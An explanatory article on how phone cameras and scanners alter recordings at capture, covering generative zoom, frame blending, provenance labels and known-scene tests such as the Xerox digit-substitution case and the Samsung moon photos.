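# When capture devices use AI to alter what they record: how to judge, preserve and oversee the record

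## How a recording comes to differ from what the sensor measured

Capture-time editing is any change a device makes to a recording between the sensor's measurement and the first saved file. Phones, medical scanners and speech recorders all do some of it, increasingly with machine-learning models that estimate what the scene contains. This matters most to the reviewer, the person who later relies on the record to judge what happened. An investigator or a judge, for example, was usually not at the scene and has only the file.

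*Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) describes a car too far away for a phone's lens to resolve the characters on its licence plate. The phone's zoom software sharpens the plate and saves a crisp picture in which an R has become an A, an M has become an N, and an 8 looks like a B. Few people would question the file, since it came straight from the camera.

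The plate is an illustration and does not come from a real investigation. Four of the five authors did the work at Samsung, but they ran their experiments with public models on public image collections, because outsiders can rarely obtain the intermediate images inside a phone. The experiments did produce errors of the same type. One text-sharpening model turned the letters GQB on a plate into 608, and in a photograph of distant text the word "mail" became "mall". The authors picked the GQB example by hand, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

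### The processing chain of a phone camera

A camera sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, roughly one for each pixel. The cells cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers put a red, green or blue filter over each one, and each cell measures only that colour. These readings are the raw data. A dedicated chip, the image signal processor (ISP), turns them into a viewable picture within milliseconds. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual steps, though the order varies between manufacturers and many of the algorithms are trade secrets.

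The ISP first subtracts the faint signal that the sensor produces even in total darkness, fills in dead pixels from their neighbours, and brightens the edges of the frame, where less light arrives. Each pixel sits behind a colour filter and measures only red, green or blue, so the ISP then estimates the other two values from the pixels around it, a step called demosaicing. Two out of every three colour values in an ordinary digital photograph are therefore estimates.

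A phone's small sensor gathers little light, so its readings fluctuate at random. To reduce this noise, the software averages each pixel with others that resemble it. If it does this too aggressively, it also removes fine texture.

Most phones also combine several exposures into one photo. While the camera app is open, the phone keeps the most recent frames in memory. When the user presses the shutter, the software picks a base frame close to that moment, aligns the others to it and merges them. Google's HDR+, an early system of this kind, merges two to eight frames before demosaicing. Where another frame differs from the base frame by more than noise would explain, perhaps because somebody moved, HDR+ falls back on the base frame. In a still scene, averaging nine frames cuts the noise to about a third. The extra information is real because it comes from further measurements of the same scene.

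The ISP then removes the colour cast of the lighting, compresses the sensor's wide range of brightness levels into the narrower range that a saved picture can hold, and adjusts the colours to taste. Manufacturers have experts tune the result by eye, and some sell the same camera with more vivid colours in one part of the world than in another.

Zoom and low-light enhancement come near the end. Hand tremor shifts each frame slightly, and software can combine the shifted frames to recover detail that no single frame holds. But this works only up to about twofold magnification. Beyond that, the software has to crop the picture and enlarge it by estimating pixels that the sensor never measured. Finally, the ISP compresses the picture, typically as a JPEG, and saves it.

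Conventional signal processing can blur or tint a picture, but it is unlikely to produce new letters. A learned model can produce them, and manufacturers can put one at almost any point in the processing chain. In *Advocating Pixel-level Authentication of Camera-captured Images*, Punnappurath, Zhao and colleagues describe a demosaicing network that invents detail around the edges of windows and an exposure-correction model that adds clouds to a sky. But the late steps are the riskiest. Engineers generally design the early steps, and train their models, to recover the signal accurately, while they design and train the late ones to make the picture look better. The late steps also change the picture most where the measurement is poorest, as in a tiny crop of a distant object or a dark, noisy scene. According to Masud and colleagues, invented content becomes more likely as the zoom factor rises.

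### Training for accuracy and training for realism

Demosaicing and enlargement both reconstruct a scene by estimating it from measurements that do not fully determine it. Whether a model invents detail in the process depends heavily on how engineers trained it. They usually give the model degraded pictures, compare its output with the good originals, and adjust the model to improve a score.

One possible score is pixel error, such as the average squared difference between the output and the original. The output with the lowest expected squared error is an average of all the originals that could have produced the measurement, weighted by how likely each is. If a smudge could be an 8 or a B, that output is a blurred mix of the two.

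*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) gives a simple example in which the original signal is −1, 0 or 1 and the measurement adds random noise with a variance of 1. If the three values are equally common and the reading is 0.6, the paper's formula puts the estimate with the least expected squared error at about 0.32, a value the original can never have. The equivalent in a photograph is blur, which is unattractive but lets the viewer see that information is missing.

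The alternative is to score realism. In a generative adversarial network, for instance, a second network is trained to distinguish the model's outputs from genuine images, and the model is trained to produce outputs that the second network cannot distinguish. An answer of 0.32 would fail this test, so the output has to be −1, 0 or 1. With a reading of 0.6, even the most likely of these, 1, is wrong about 55% of the time, and the output does not show this uncertainty.

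An image can look realistic without having any connection to the scene. Blau and Michaeli point out that an algorithm could achieve perfect realism by ignoring the measurement and returning a random genuine photograph. Engineers therefore usually combine a score for realism with one for accuracy and choose how to weigh them. The two goals are provably at odds, so engineers cannot maximize both, and *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) links greater realism to greater uncertainty in the estimate.

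One experiment by Masud and colleagues shows the effect of the training goal. The developers of Real-ESRGAN, a public model for enlarging pictures, released one version trained on pixel error alone and another trained further for realism. Masud and colleagues treated the first version's output as authentic and the second's as hallucinated. In one portrait a brown eye turned green. Calling the pixel-error output "authentic" is a convention, since it is also an estimate, but it tends to blur where the measurement lacks detail.

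Hallucinated detail is content in a record that looks realistic but is false to the scene. It includes false absences; in another of these pictures, for example, the strap of a bag vanished. Most hallucinated detail is harmless, such as a crisper edge or a more convincing texture. It becomes serious when it affects something a reviewer needs to read or recognise.

### Four kinds of change

How a device alters a recording also depends on inferred intent, which is what the device infers the user wants. On 12 August 2026, people in Europe photographed a solar eclipse with the Xiaomi 17 Ultra. The phone's "Supermoon Mode" turned on automatically and laid a lunar surface over the sun, according to Creative Bloq's *This smartphone's solar eclipse fail shows the problem with AI-enhanced photography*. The inference was understandable, because when people zoom in on a bright disc in the sky, it is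 usually the moon. But this time it was wrong, and the phone replaced the subject of the photograph.

The eclipse is an extreme case. It helps to separate changes at capture into four kinds, based on where the new pixel values come from.

Correcting a known distortion is the mildest kind of alteration. For example, the manufacturer measures at the factory how brightness falls off towards the edges of the frame, and the image signal processor (ISP) reverses the effect. The correction depends mainly on the device and very little on the scene, so someone with the calibration data could check it.

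A device may also choose among real frames. The sensor measured everything in the result, but not necessarily at the same instant. If a phone takes one person's face from one frame and a second person's from the next, so that both have their eyes open, each face is genuine but the photo shows a moment that never happened. This hardly matters in a family portrait, but it could matter a good deal if the question is who was looking at whom.

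Some devices go further and fill in detail from a prior, the assumptions a model holds about how scenes look before it processes the measurement. These usually come from training data. In 2021 Delbracio and colleagues still considered generative models a poor fit for phones, because they needed too much computing power and left flaws that customers would not accept. According to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*, the Pixel 10 Pro now uses a diffusion model, which forms an image by removing noise, for zoom of up to 100x, the first such model in the company's camera app. Its successor reaches 120x. Simons and AssembleDebug (2026) report in *Samsung could follow Pixel's Pro Zoom with new AI-powered Zoom enhancer* that HONOR and vivo also use generative AI for long-range zoom. They found unfinished code for a similar Samsung tool, but it is in the gallery app and would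 apparently work on photographs that the phone has already saved.

Google does not apply the model to people, but the results on other subjects can be odd. Android Authority published a 100x Pixel shot of a passenger jet with spindly wings, an engine that did not touch the wing, and a nose that looked stuck on. Anyone can see that something went wrong in that image, but a wrong character on a licence plate is harder to notice because it looks like any other character.

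Finally, a device can replace content, as the Xiaomi phone did. The measurement then does little more than trigger the choice of replacement, and the visible detail comes from elsewhere. No sharp line separates filling in from replacing, because the weaker the measurement, the more of the picture the prior has to supply.

### The argument that every photograph is processed

Many photographers and engineers would reply that none of this is fundamentally new, and that singling out AI is arbitrary because there is no unedited photograph to defend. Raw sensor values do not make a viewable image, as Apple (2026) acknowledges in describing its system for verified photographs, so every digital photograph anyone has seen has been processed. Ansel Adams lightened and darkened parts of his prints in the darkroom, and phone software now does much the same with algorithms. Night modes are often designed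 to produce an attractive picture of a dark place rather than a faithful one. Phone portraits blur the background to imitate a lens the phone does not have. As early as 2019, Korus and Memon warned in *Neural Imaging Pipelines* that final photographs "cease to resemble the original signals captured by the sensor(s)".

Conventional processing can make a photograph misleading even when no generative model is involved. When wildfire smoke turned Californian skies dark orange, nearly all cameras failed to capture the colour because their makers had tuned them for ordinary conditions and pleasing pictures.

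We can still distinguish between particular details in a photograph by asking whether each would have come out differently if the scene had been different in that respect. Demosaicing normally passes this test for anything larger than a few pixels, because it estimates colours from neighbouring measurements. The eclipse photograph fails because the lunar surface would have appeared whatever the face of the sun looked like. The licence plate passes in part. The picture would have shown no plate if there had been none, but an R and an A might well have produced the same letter. The photograph can therefore be good evidence that a car was there, even if it is worthless for identifying the car.

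Samsung has defended its phones' moon photographs by saying that the phone only sharpens real detail and does not generate new imagery, according to Creative Bloq. Apple requires that its verified images faithfully show what the sensor captured, and that outsiders can check every transformation between the raw pixels and the viewable picture. Apple's standard is stricter because it does not rely on the manufacturer's word.

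### What makes a change silent

Devices often make these changes silently, but silence has degrees. Three questions establish how much a reviewer can find out:

- Did the device or its maker tell the user?
- Does the file mark the change?
- Does the unedited data survive?

A phone's settings can disclose an alteration that the user, or someone who later receives the photograph, may not know about. Xiaomi did not hide Supermoon Mode, since owners could switch it off in the settings. But the mode started by itself, and some users learned what it did only when they saw a moon where the sun should have been. A clear notice on the screen helps only the person holding the phone, so a judge who receives the file two years later needs a mark in the file itself.

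Punnappurath and colleagues propose one such mark, a mask that the camera stores with the picture to flag each pixel that a model may have invented. With the mask, the judge would know to distrust the first digit of a plate, but could not see what the camera had before the model ran. That requires keeping some of the earlier data or, as Masud and colleagues propose, enough information to recover it. On the iPhone 18 Pro, Apple now offers a mode in which the sensor signs its own data, so that the owner can later have both the normal photograph and a minimally processed version (Gregory, 2026, *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*). The photographer has to switch it on before taking the picture, so it is little help with a photograph that turns out to be important only afterwards.

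Keeping a raw file will often be the simpler answer, but many phones build even the raw file by merging a burst of frames. Punnappurath and colleagues warn that if a generative model does the merging, the raw file may also contain invented detail.

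## Identifying which phone features add or replace content

To find out whether a phone could have added or replaced part of a photograph, a reviewer needs the exact model and a list of the features it had at the time. Makers publish a lot about these features, but rarely in one place. Their launch announcements and store pages describe what a feature is for. Their help pages are more useful because they usually explain what triggers the feature, which settings control it and which files the phone saves. People who have used the phone can report whether the feature works as described.

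The maker's verbs are a first clue. If the maker says a phone "combines" or "merges" frames, the extra detail probably comes from further measurements. A model is probably supplying some of it if the phone is said to "rebuild" or "fill in" a picture. Google uses both kinds of wording in *How Pixel's AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away*, a store page for the Pixel 11 Pro. Up to 30x, the phone takes a burst of frames and gathers detail from the hand's natural movement. Past 30x, it uses generative AI to rebuild the image with "new, detail-rich pixels".

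Some wording doesn't make clear whether a feature adds content. A Samsung-sponsored article on Digital Camera World describes AI as "enhancing clarity" at up to 100x zoom on the Galaxy S26 Ultra, which could mean sharpening recorded detail or inventing new detail.

A feature's name can also change, and the feature may be available on only some models in a phone line. Google launched its long-range zoom as Pro Res Zoom and later shortened the name to Pro Zoom, as PhoneArena reported, so a search should cover both names. The Pixel 11 Pro and Pro XL have the feature but the base Pixel 11 does not, according to Android Authority's *Thinking of buying the base Pixel 11?* (2026).

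### Pro Res Zoom on the Pixel 10 Pro

Pro Res Zoom operates above 30x, up to 100x. The telephoto lens magnifies only five times, so at 100x the phone has to enlarge the picture another twentyfold, using a crop that covers one 400th of the sensor's area. The sensor has 48 million cells, so the crop provides about 120,000 readings per frame, as many as the pixels in a 400 by 300 picture. Extra frames add some information, but the model still has to fill in a great deal. At the Pixel 11 Pro's maximum of 120x, the same arithmetic gives about 83,000 readings.

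According to Google's *Take high-quality photos on your Pixel phone or tablet*, each press of the shutter above 30x zoom produces two images, one enhanced with generative AI and one without. The phone still processes the second image in the conventional way, so it is not raw data, but it shows roughly what the model had to work with. Some phones come with the model installed, while on others the owner has to download it first. Once it is installed, the user only has to zoom in far enough and press the shutter.

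The model skips people but enhances everything around them, as Johnson explains in *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera*, so a single photograph can show a blurred passer-by in front of a sharp, partly invented shopfront. The safeguard also depends on the software detecting the person, which is presumably hardest in the small, blurred crops where the model adds most. In *Inside Pixel 10 Pro's 100x AI-Powered Pro Zoom Camera*, Google recommends the zoom for school plays and concerts, where the audience mostly wants to see the performers, whom the model is meant to skip.

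Google also labels the result as edited with AI tools, in signed data attached to the file.

### How a diffusion model fills in a blurred crop

Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to a large collection of clear photographs in stages, until little of each picture remains. The model learns to reverse this by estimating the clean picture from the noisy one. An image generator starts from pure noise and repeats this estimation many times, so that a picture gradually forms. A zoom model starts instead from the poor crop, which already contains some rough shapes and colours.

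Suppose the crop shows a reddish smear crossed by faint, regular lines. In the training photographs, smears like this were nearly always brick walls, so the model produces bricks and mortar. The position of the wall and perhaps the spacing of the lines come from the measurement, but the grain of each brick comes from other walls in the training photographs. This usually works well enough for bricks, because one brick looks much like the next, but badly for a shop sign, because many words could have left the same smear.

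Google's model is a latent diffusion model, which works on a compressed version of the picture rather than directly on the pixels. It needs only one step to remove noise, which helps a phone run it quickly. Isaac Reynolds, who manages the Pixel camera, told Johnson that his team had cut the running time from about a minute to four or five seconds. Google explains in *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* that the model starts from the few shapes and colours available and adds details that the sensor "couldn't physically capture".

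Many diffusion models use fresh random noise each time they run, so the same crop can give different results. For *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025), Android Authority enlarged a small, AI-generated portrait in eight separate runs with identical settings. The eight faces differed slightly in their eyes, eyebrows and hairlines. The test did not use Google's model, but it illustrates why Google chose to leave people out. Identical faces would not have shown that the result was accurate, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

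In a briefing before the launch, Google told Android Authority that the zoom was best for landscapes and landmarks, and that wildlife looked better between about 30x and 60x. According to the site, this is because fur is harder to imitate convincingly than stone.

### Auto Best Take and the choice of moment

Auto Best Take can change a group photograph without inventing any texture. Google said in its launch announcement that the Pixel 10 detects a group photo and examines up to 150 frames within several seconds for one in which everyone looks good. If it finds none, it blends faces from different frames into one picture.

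Auto Best Take makes composites of Pixel 10 group photos only under certain conditions, though someone who read only the announcement might suspect every group photo. Google explains in its help pages that the group must include at least two faces and that the feature needs the Google Photos app as well as the camera. According to *Get a great photo every time with Top Shot*, the owner must also turn on both Auto Best Take and Top Shot, a second setting that takes a burst and picks the best frame.

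Auto Best Take may do little even when it is switched on. In Android Authority's *I've had the Pixel 10 for 10 months, and I'm still confused*, published in June 2026, a reviewer who had taken more than 4,000 photos and videos with the phone could not identify any picture that the feature had definitely made. Google had added a separate switch for it only a few weeks earlier. With the switch on, the reviewer repeatedly took two photos of a couple, with a different person turning away in each. Usually the phone saved only those two. A few times there was a third photo that the reviewer did not remember taking, in which both people's expressions differed slightly from those in the other two.

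The provenance data labeled the third photo as an ordinary camera picture with no edits. If the phone had blended it, the label was wrong, because the manual version of Best Take marks its results as edited. But Top Shot could have saved a genuine extra frame, or the reviewer could have touched the shutter by accident. Google did not answer the reviewer's questions, and none of the reviewer's colleagues had seen an automatic blend on their own phones.

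If the question is who was looking at whom, a missing edit label on a Pixel group photo is weak evidence that the moment happened. The neighbouring frames would help much more, if the owner still has them. A record of the phone's settings when the photo was taken would also be useful, because the owner or an update may have changed them since.

The Pixel 11 phones can also choose the moment through Magic Capture. The user records a video and the phone picks still pictures from it, largely favouring smiles, faces turned to the camera, attractive colours and action, according to PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026). Each still may be genuine, yet the set will make a tense family gathering look happier than it was. The user also gets the video, at a lower resolution than the stills, and can search it for moments the phone did not pick.

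### Samsung, Apple and Chinese phones in 2026

The Galaxy S26 Ultra offers extensive generative editing, but only after the user taps a symbol below a picture in the gallery, according to PetaPixel's *Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra Review* (2026). Joshua Cho, who heads the Samsung team responsible for everything from capture to sharing, said in MySmartPrice's *From Megapixels to Meaning* that the S26 series had "fully moved to AI-based image signal processing", so learned models also help process ordinary pictures. His statement does not establish whether they add anything that was not in the scene. An older Samsung feature, Scene Optimiser, recognises subjects such as the moon and enhances their detail. Samsung says users can turn it off in the camera settings.

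Switching to a raw mode does not guarantee an unprocessed image. PetaPixel found that the S26 Ultra's Pro mode saves a lightly processed raw file from a single frame, while the separate Expert RAW app stacks several frames. But VietNamNet, a Vietnamese news site, reports that Samsung's Pro mode also uses some multi-frame processing. The Pixel 11 Pro's raw files include the user's chosen colour style, although PetaPixel could largely reverse it.

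Apple keeps its generative tools in the Photos app, for use after capture. Clean Up removes objects, Extend adds scenery around the edges, and Spatial Reframing shifts the viewpoint. In an interview covered by 9to5Mac's *Apple explains the goal of iOS 27's new AI features in Photos*, Apple's Della Huff said that Spatial Reframing generates new content only where the perspective has shifted. According to Gadget Hacks, Extend can add at most 25% on each side and works only once per picture, so that repeated use doesn't take the result further from the original.

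Apple (2026) says the iPhone 18 Pro's main camera also has a new computational imaging pipeline for "sharper, more detailed shots". Apple does not specify in its announcement whether the additional detail comes from the new sensor, from merging frames or from a learned model. In 2025, AppleInsider argued that Apple's algorithms worked only with data the camera had captured, but that was before this pipeline and the latest editing tools.

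Among Chinese makers, Xiaomi gives users a button to reduce or turn off AI enhancement, according to VietNamNet, which also reports that the company's Supermoon Mode covered up the eclipsed sun. Android Authority reports that OPPO's AI Telescope Zoom fills in missing detail at extreme distances on the Find X8 series and the OnePlus 13. These phones are older than the others compared here.

In the table, "not stated" means that neither the makers' statements nor the hands-on reports discussed here settle the point.

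| Feature | Trigger | What it changes | On by default? | Labelled? | Original kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pro Zoom (Pixel 10 Pro and 11 Pro) | Zoom above 30x | Rebuilds fine detail, except on people | Yes, once the model is on the phone | Yes, on the Pixel 10 Pro | Yes, on the Pixel 10 Pro: a second image without generative AI |
| Google Auto Best Take (Pixel 10 and later) | Group photo with two or more faces | May blend faces from several frames | No, the owner turns on two settings | Uncertain: a suspected blend had no edit label | Not stated |
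| Google Magic Capture (Pixel 11) | User chooses the mode | Selects stills from a recorded moment | No | Not stated | Yes, as lower-resolution video |
| Samsung 100x zoom (Galaxy S26 Ultra) | Long-range zoom | Stabilises and "enhances"; invention not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Samsung Scene Optimiser (moon feature since the Galaxy S21) | Camera recognises a subject | Enhances detail, including on the moon | Not stated; users can turn it off | Not stated | Not stated |
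| Samsung generative editing (Galaxy S26) | User starts an edit in the gallery | Removes, adds or restyles content | No | Samsung says it follows authenticity standards | Not stated |
| Apple Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing (iOS 27) | User starts an edit in Photos | Removes objects or fills new areas | No | Hidden SynthID mark promised for most edited images | Not stated; a signed reference exists if the user chose that mode beforehand |
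| Xiaomi Supermoon Mode (17 Ultra) | Camera takes a bright disc for the moon | Replaces the surface of the disc | It started by itself; users can turn it off | Not stated | Not stated |
| OPPO AI Telescope Zoom (Find X8, OnePlus 13) | Extreme zoom | Fills in missing detail | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The many gaps in the table are also a finding. Google's zoom generates more content than most features in the table, but it is also among the best documented. A reviewer who has both of its images is better placed than one who has a single file from a phone whose maker promises only "clarity".

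### Documented errors

Generative zoom's most obvious weakness is lettering. PetaPixel found that the Pixel 11 Pro's model replaces writing that is too small to read with nonsense shapes. The writer John Scalzi had similar trouble with the Pixel 10 Pro. In AppleInsider's samples, the phone turned a blurry strawberry into a convincing one but left the text on three wooden signs indistinct.

Viewers can at least see that nonsense lettering is wrong, but other errors are harder to spot. VietNamNet describes a photo of a shopfront, taken at 100x zoom, in which the phone gave a fridge a different, prettier handle. The site does not identify the phone or the photographer, so this is only an anecdote. But one would expect this kind of error from a model trained on many images of fridge handles, and only someone who knew that fridge would notice it.

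An Android Authority writer described a 100x zoom picture from the Pixel 10 Pro as very accurate, even though the preview had been grainy and pixelated. In another Android Authority comparison, the iPhone 17 Pro smoothed away the rough paint on a ship's hull and the texture of its ropes, while the Pixel preserved both at 20x and 40x. Only the 40x picture was in the range where the Pixel uses its generative model. Conventional processing can evidently erase real detail, so a phone without generative zoom is not necessarily more faithful. The Pixel's lettering was also sharper, but checking whether it was correct would require a closer photograph of the same ship.

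These reports do not give an error rate. Reviewers tend to publish the most striking successes and failures, and they can easily miss a plausible mistake. The examples are more useful for showing which details to distrust, starting with small text and the exact shape of distant objects.

Editing tools can also do more than the user asked for. When PetaPixel's reviewer asked the Galaxy S26 Ultra to change a photo's colours, the phone sometimes deleted people in the distance as well. An owner could therefore sincerely tell an investigator that they had only warmed the colours, without knowing that the tool had also removed people.

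### What the makers think a photograph is for

Camera managers have defended these features with arguments of varying strength. In Domus' *What is a photograph in the age of AI, according to Google*, Michael Specht, a product manager for the Pixel camera, argued that AI can restore a picture to match what the photographer saw. A photo of a moving subject in low light often comes out noisy and blurred, which is not how the subject looked to the photographer. Specht's argument is reasonable for noise in a dim room, because the photographer saw the scene and somebody else who was there could say whether the picture is right.

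Reynolds appealed to memory instead. In WBUR's January 2025 radio programme *Does a picture prove anything anymore?*, he gave the example of a holiday photo with a forgotten coffee mug on the windowsill. He remembers joy and family from such mornings, so removing the mug gives him a photo that "better matches my memory". He was defending Magic Editor, which people use after taking a picture. When Google later put generative AI into the camera itself, he told Johnson that Pro Res Zoom was "tuned very carefully to just be a picture" and did not change what people expect from a camera.

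Neither argument fits extreme zoom very well. Android Authority pointed out that the photographer's own eyes could not have seen what was there at 100x. If nobody could read a distant number plate, the picture has no sight or memory of it to match, and the only remaining hope is that the result looks good.

Cho told MySmartPrice that image quality alone is not enough and that what matters is "understanding the intention of the user". Apple presents itself as more restrained. Its camera chief, Jon McCormack, said the company was not "doing AI for the sake of AI", according to *Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*. But Apple's new tools also let people change a composition after capture, so the difference from its rivals is partly one of degree.

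For most photographs, the makers have a good case. Few people want a noisy picture of their child's birthday, and nobody needs it to be forensically accurate. But people also use the same phone to photograph the damage after a car accident or a burst pipe. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Reynolds on the same programme that photographs also serve as evidence in court and in war-crimes prosecutions. "Photography is not just about honeymoon photos," he said. The host, Meghna Chakrabarti, added that many drivers first take a picture for the insurer after a minor collision.

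Farid said that some insurers now require customers to take photos with apps that authenticate each image as it is captured. Courts have less control because they have to work with whatever people recorded. Designing phones to follow the user's intention cannot solve this, since users often don't know when they take a picture that it will become evidence. A recording can also change after it leaves the phone. In 2025, YouTube used machine learning to sharpen and clean up some uploaded videos without first telling their creators.

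Owners may not be able to explain what their phones did to a picture, even when the maker has published it. Soon after the Pixel 11 Pro went on sale, some owners photographed a partial lunar eclipse and posted the pictures online to show how good the camera was. Many did not realise that generative AI had rebuilt the pictures, Droid Life reported. An investigator who asks a witness whether they used AI should also ask how far they zoomed in and whether the phone saved a second version.

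## Testing a device on a scene whose content is known

Most of the errors described so far were noticed because someone could see that the lettering was nonsense or happened to be familiar with the fridge. Testers who choose the scene don't have to rely on such luck. The simplest test uses a target, such as a picture on a monitor, from which the tester has removed some detail, for example by blurring it. If the saved file shows convincing detail anyway, the device has added it rather than recovered it, since many different originals would look the same after enough blurring. A tester can also leave the detail in place and check whether the saved file keeps it.

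Neither version requires access to the device's software. Customers ran two well-known tests of this kind, one on office scanners in 2013 and one on a phone in 2023.

### Digit substitutions in Xerox scanners

In July 2013 David Kriesel, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Bonn, found that a Xerox machine had changed some of the room areas printed on a floor plan he scanned. As Kriesel explains in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the error stood out because the scan listed one room at about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it at only 14.

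The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, according to TechCentral.ie's *Xerox scanners found to sometimes alter numbers* (2013). One machine, a WorkCentre 7535, labelled all three 14.13. A WorkCentre 7556 did the same on its first run, but it produced 17.42 twice and 21.11 once on the second, and 14.13 twice and 17.42 once on the third. Kriesel had turned off text recognition, so that could not have caused the errors. The numbers were right when he saved the scan as a TIFF, which reproduced the page pixel for pixel, and this pointed to the compression in the PDFs as the cause.

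The PDFs used JBIG2, a format that stores scanned text in small files. The software cut each page into segments, grouped those that looked alike, saved only one segment from each group and reused it for the others. If it grouped a 6 with an 8 and saved the 8, the page showed a crisp 8 in place of the 6. A safer way of using JBIG2 also saves the differences between each segment and its replacement, so that software can restore the original. Kriesel concluded that Xerox had left out this step.

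The software used no AI, but it replaced parts of the page, so its errors could be as hard to notice as a generative model's. In a cost table, it changed a 65 to an 85, and the error was noticed only because such tables usually list their figures in ascending order.

Kriesel then made a test page. He printed rows of numbers in 7-point Arial, scanned them and used text-recognition software to compare the scan with the original. Because that software also makes mistakes, he said, a person has to check the apparent errors by eye. Many sixes had become eights in the scan. He published a clean copy of the page so that other owners could print it and test their machines.

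Kriesel also reports in *Xerox investigating latest mangling test findings* that whole groups of digits in the scans were identical down to the pixel, a sign of substitution. His paper original had already been through a printer and a scanner, so even two genuine eights should have differed by a few specks. Identical digits show that the software reused a segment, though not that it chose the wrong one.

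Xerox's statements changed as the tests went on. The company's support staff had not heard of the problem, but a vice-president, Rick Dastin, told Kriesel on 6 August that Xerox knew the lowest quality setting, called "normal", could substitute characters. This was in the manuals. The next day Dastin wrote in *Update on Scanning Issue* that customers "will not see a character substitution issue" at the factory default, a middle setting called "higher". Two days later Kriesel got wrong numbers at that setting too, while scanning at a finer resolution than Xerox required.

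Kriesel then tried the remaining setting, "highest", with the same result. He compared the file sizes to check that the machine had applied each setting, as he describes in *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545*. They were 21, 34 and 67 KB, which was plausible for three levels of compression. On 11 August Dastin conceded that a software bug affected all three settings. The bug was eight years old, and by Kriesel's account it affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Xerox began releasing patches on 22 August, after Kriesel had tested one and found it worked.

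Xerox attributed the problem to "stress documents", which had small type, were hard to read or had been scanned several times. This explanation has some merit, since Kriesel himself thought that specks from the earlier printing and scanning might have contributed. But the sixes on his page were easy to read, and small type is ordinary on a floor plan or an invoice. The PDF Association reported that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security later prohibited federal agencies from using pattern-matching compression for legally relevant scans, effective 16 March 2015.

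### The blurred moon

In March 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested the moon photographs of Samsung's Galaxy S23 Ultra. The user downloaded a sharp picture of the moon, shrank it to 170 by 170 pixels and blurred it. According to MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023), the user also clipped the highlights, which turns the brightest areas a uniform white. The user then displayed the picture on a monitor, turned off the lights and photographed it from the other end of the room with the phone's zoom. The saved photo showed a moon with craters.

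Samsung had long attributed its moon photographs partly to merging many frames. Merging could not have supplied the craters here because "all the frames contain the same amount of detail", in the user's words (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Samsung responds to fake moon photo accusations*).

The phone might still have strongly sharpened faint traces that survived the blur. In a second trial, the user put two blurred moons on the screen, one full and one half. The phone sharpened the full moon and left the half moon blurred, according to HotHardware's *Are Samsung’s Space Zoom Moon Shots Fake?*. Sharpening the whole picture would have affected both. But the two moons had different shapes, so the trial doesn't establish why the software treated only one as the moon.

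In another trial the user pasted a plain grey square onto the blurred moon, and the phone gave the square a moon-like texture. PetaPixel's *Samsung Explains the Tech Behind its ‘Faked’ Moon Photos* (2023) and Android Authority's *Daily Authority* (2023) both describe this result. It is the hardest to explain as sharpening, because a uniform patch has no detail to sharpen.

The trials don't prove HotHardware's conclusion that the phone was laying a stored picture of the moon over the photograph. A model trained on enough pictures of the moon could produce the same craters without storing any one of them, though in either case the detail would not come from the scene.

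### Failed replications and trigger conditions

Earlier attempts to trick Samsung's phones had failed. In 2021, after a YouTuber claimed that the Galaxy S21 Ultra put lunar texture on anything that resembled the moon, a reviewer for the technology site Input photographed a clove of garlic against a black background at 100x zoom. The phone added no lunar texture to the garlic or to a picture of the moon on a monitor. Another reviewer, Michael Fisher, got the same result with a ping-pong ball on a black blanket, even when he lit it from below.

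Input's reviewer then photographed the real moon with both the phone and a Sony camera with a long lens. The craters lined up almost perfectly, and the reviewer concluded that the phone's pictures were genuine. But we always see nearly the same side of the moon, so a model that had learned what the moon looks like would also put the craters in the right places. The comparison therefore shows that the picture was accurate, but not how much of it came from the phone's sensor.

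The 2023 result was also hard to repeat. In Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?*, Sean Riley reports that he started from the same original picture of the moon and got, at best, a slightly less blurry version of his target. More than half a dozen of his colleagues also failed. The software version, room brightness, amount of blur or monitor could have differed, and Riley did not accuse the user of lying. Tom's Guide also failed to repeat the result, and suggested that Samsung might have changed the processing in response to the controversy.

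The most useful replication worked only on the second attempt. In PhoneArena's *Concluded*, the writer displayed the same blurred image of the moon on a laptop, turned off the lights and photographed it from across the room at 20x zoom. The photo looked even less like the moon than the blurred image did. The writer then stepped back into the hallway, zoomed in to probably about 50x, and got a full moon with craters.

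The lights were off both times, so room lighting is unlikely to explain the difference. Zoom is the obvious candidate, because Samsung says its moon processing applies at 25x and above. But the writer also changed the distance, so the moon's size in the frame may have mattered too. Neither Laptop Mag nor Tom's Guide gives the zoom level for its failed attempts, so we can't tell whether those attempts were below 25x.

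A feature of this kind evidently works only when several conditions are met. Samsung says the camera will not recognise the moon if clouds obscure it or if the picture shows the far side, which we never see from Earth. The garlic and the ping-pong ball may have looked too little like the moon. That does not explain why Input failed to trigger the feature with a real picture of the moon on a monitor, although Input used the S21 Ultra, an older phone with different software.

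A later bug shows how narrow the conditions for an alteration can be. Android Authority reported that a test version of Samsung's One UI 8 software turned the moon purple, apparently only when the user had set a feature called Intelligent Optimization to its maximum and zoomed past 30x. The bug changed the moon's colour rather than inventing craters. Notebookcheck added that the preview showed the right colour and only the saved photo was wrong. A tester who watched only the screen would therefore have missed the bug.

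### Samsung's explanation

Samsung (2023) published an account of the process on 15 March, days after the Reddit post, largely translated from a Korean text of the previous year. While the user zooms in, a model trained on many views of the moon detects whether the moon is in the picture and marks the area it occupies. The phone then lowers the brightness and steadies the image. Lowering the brightness also makes an early-evening sky look darker than it was.

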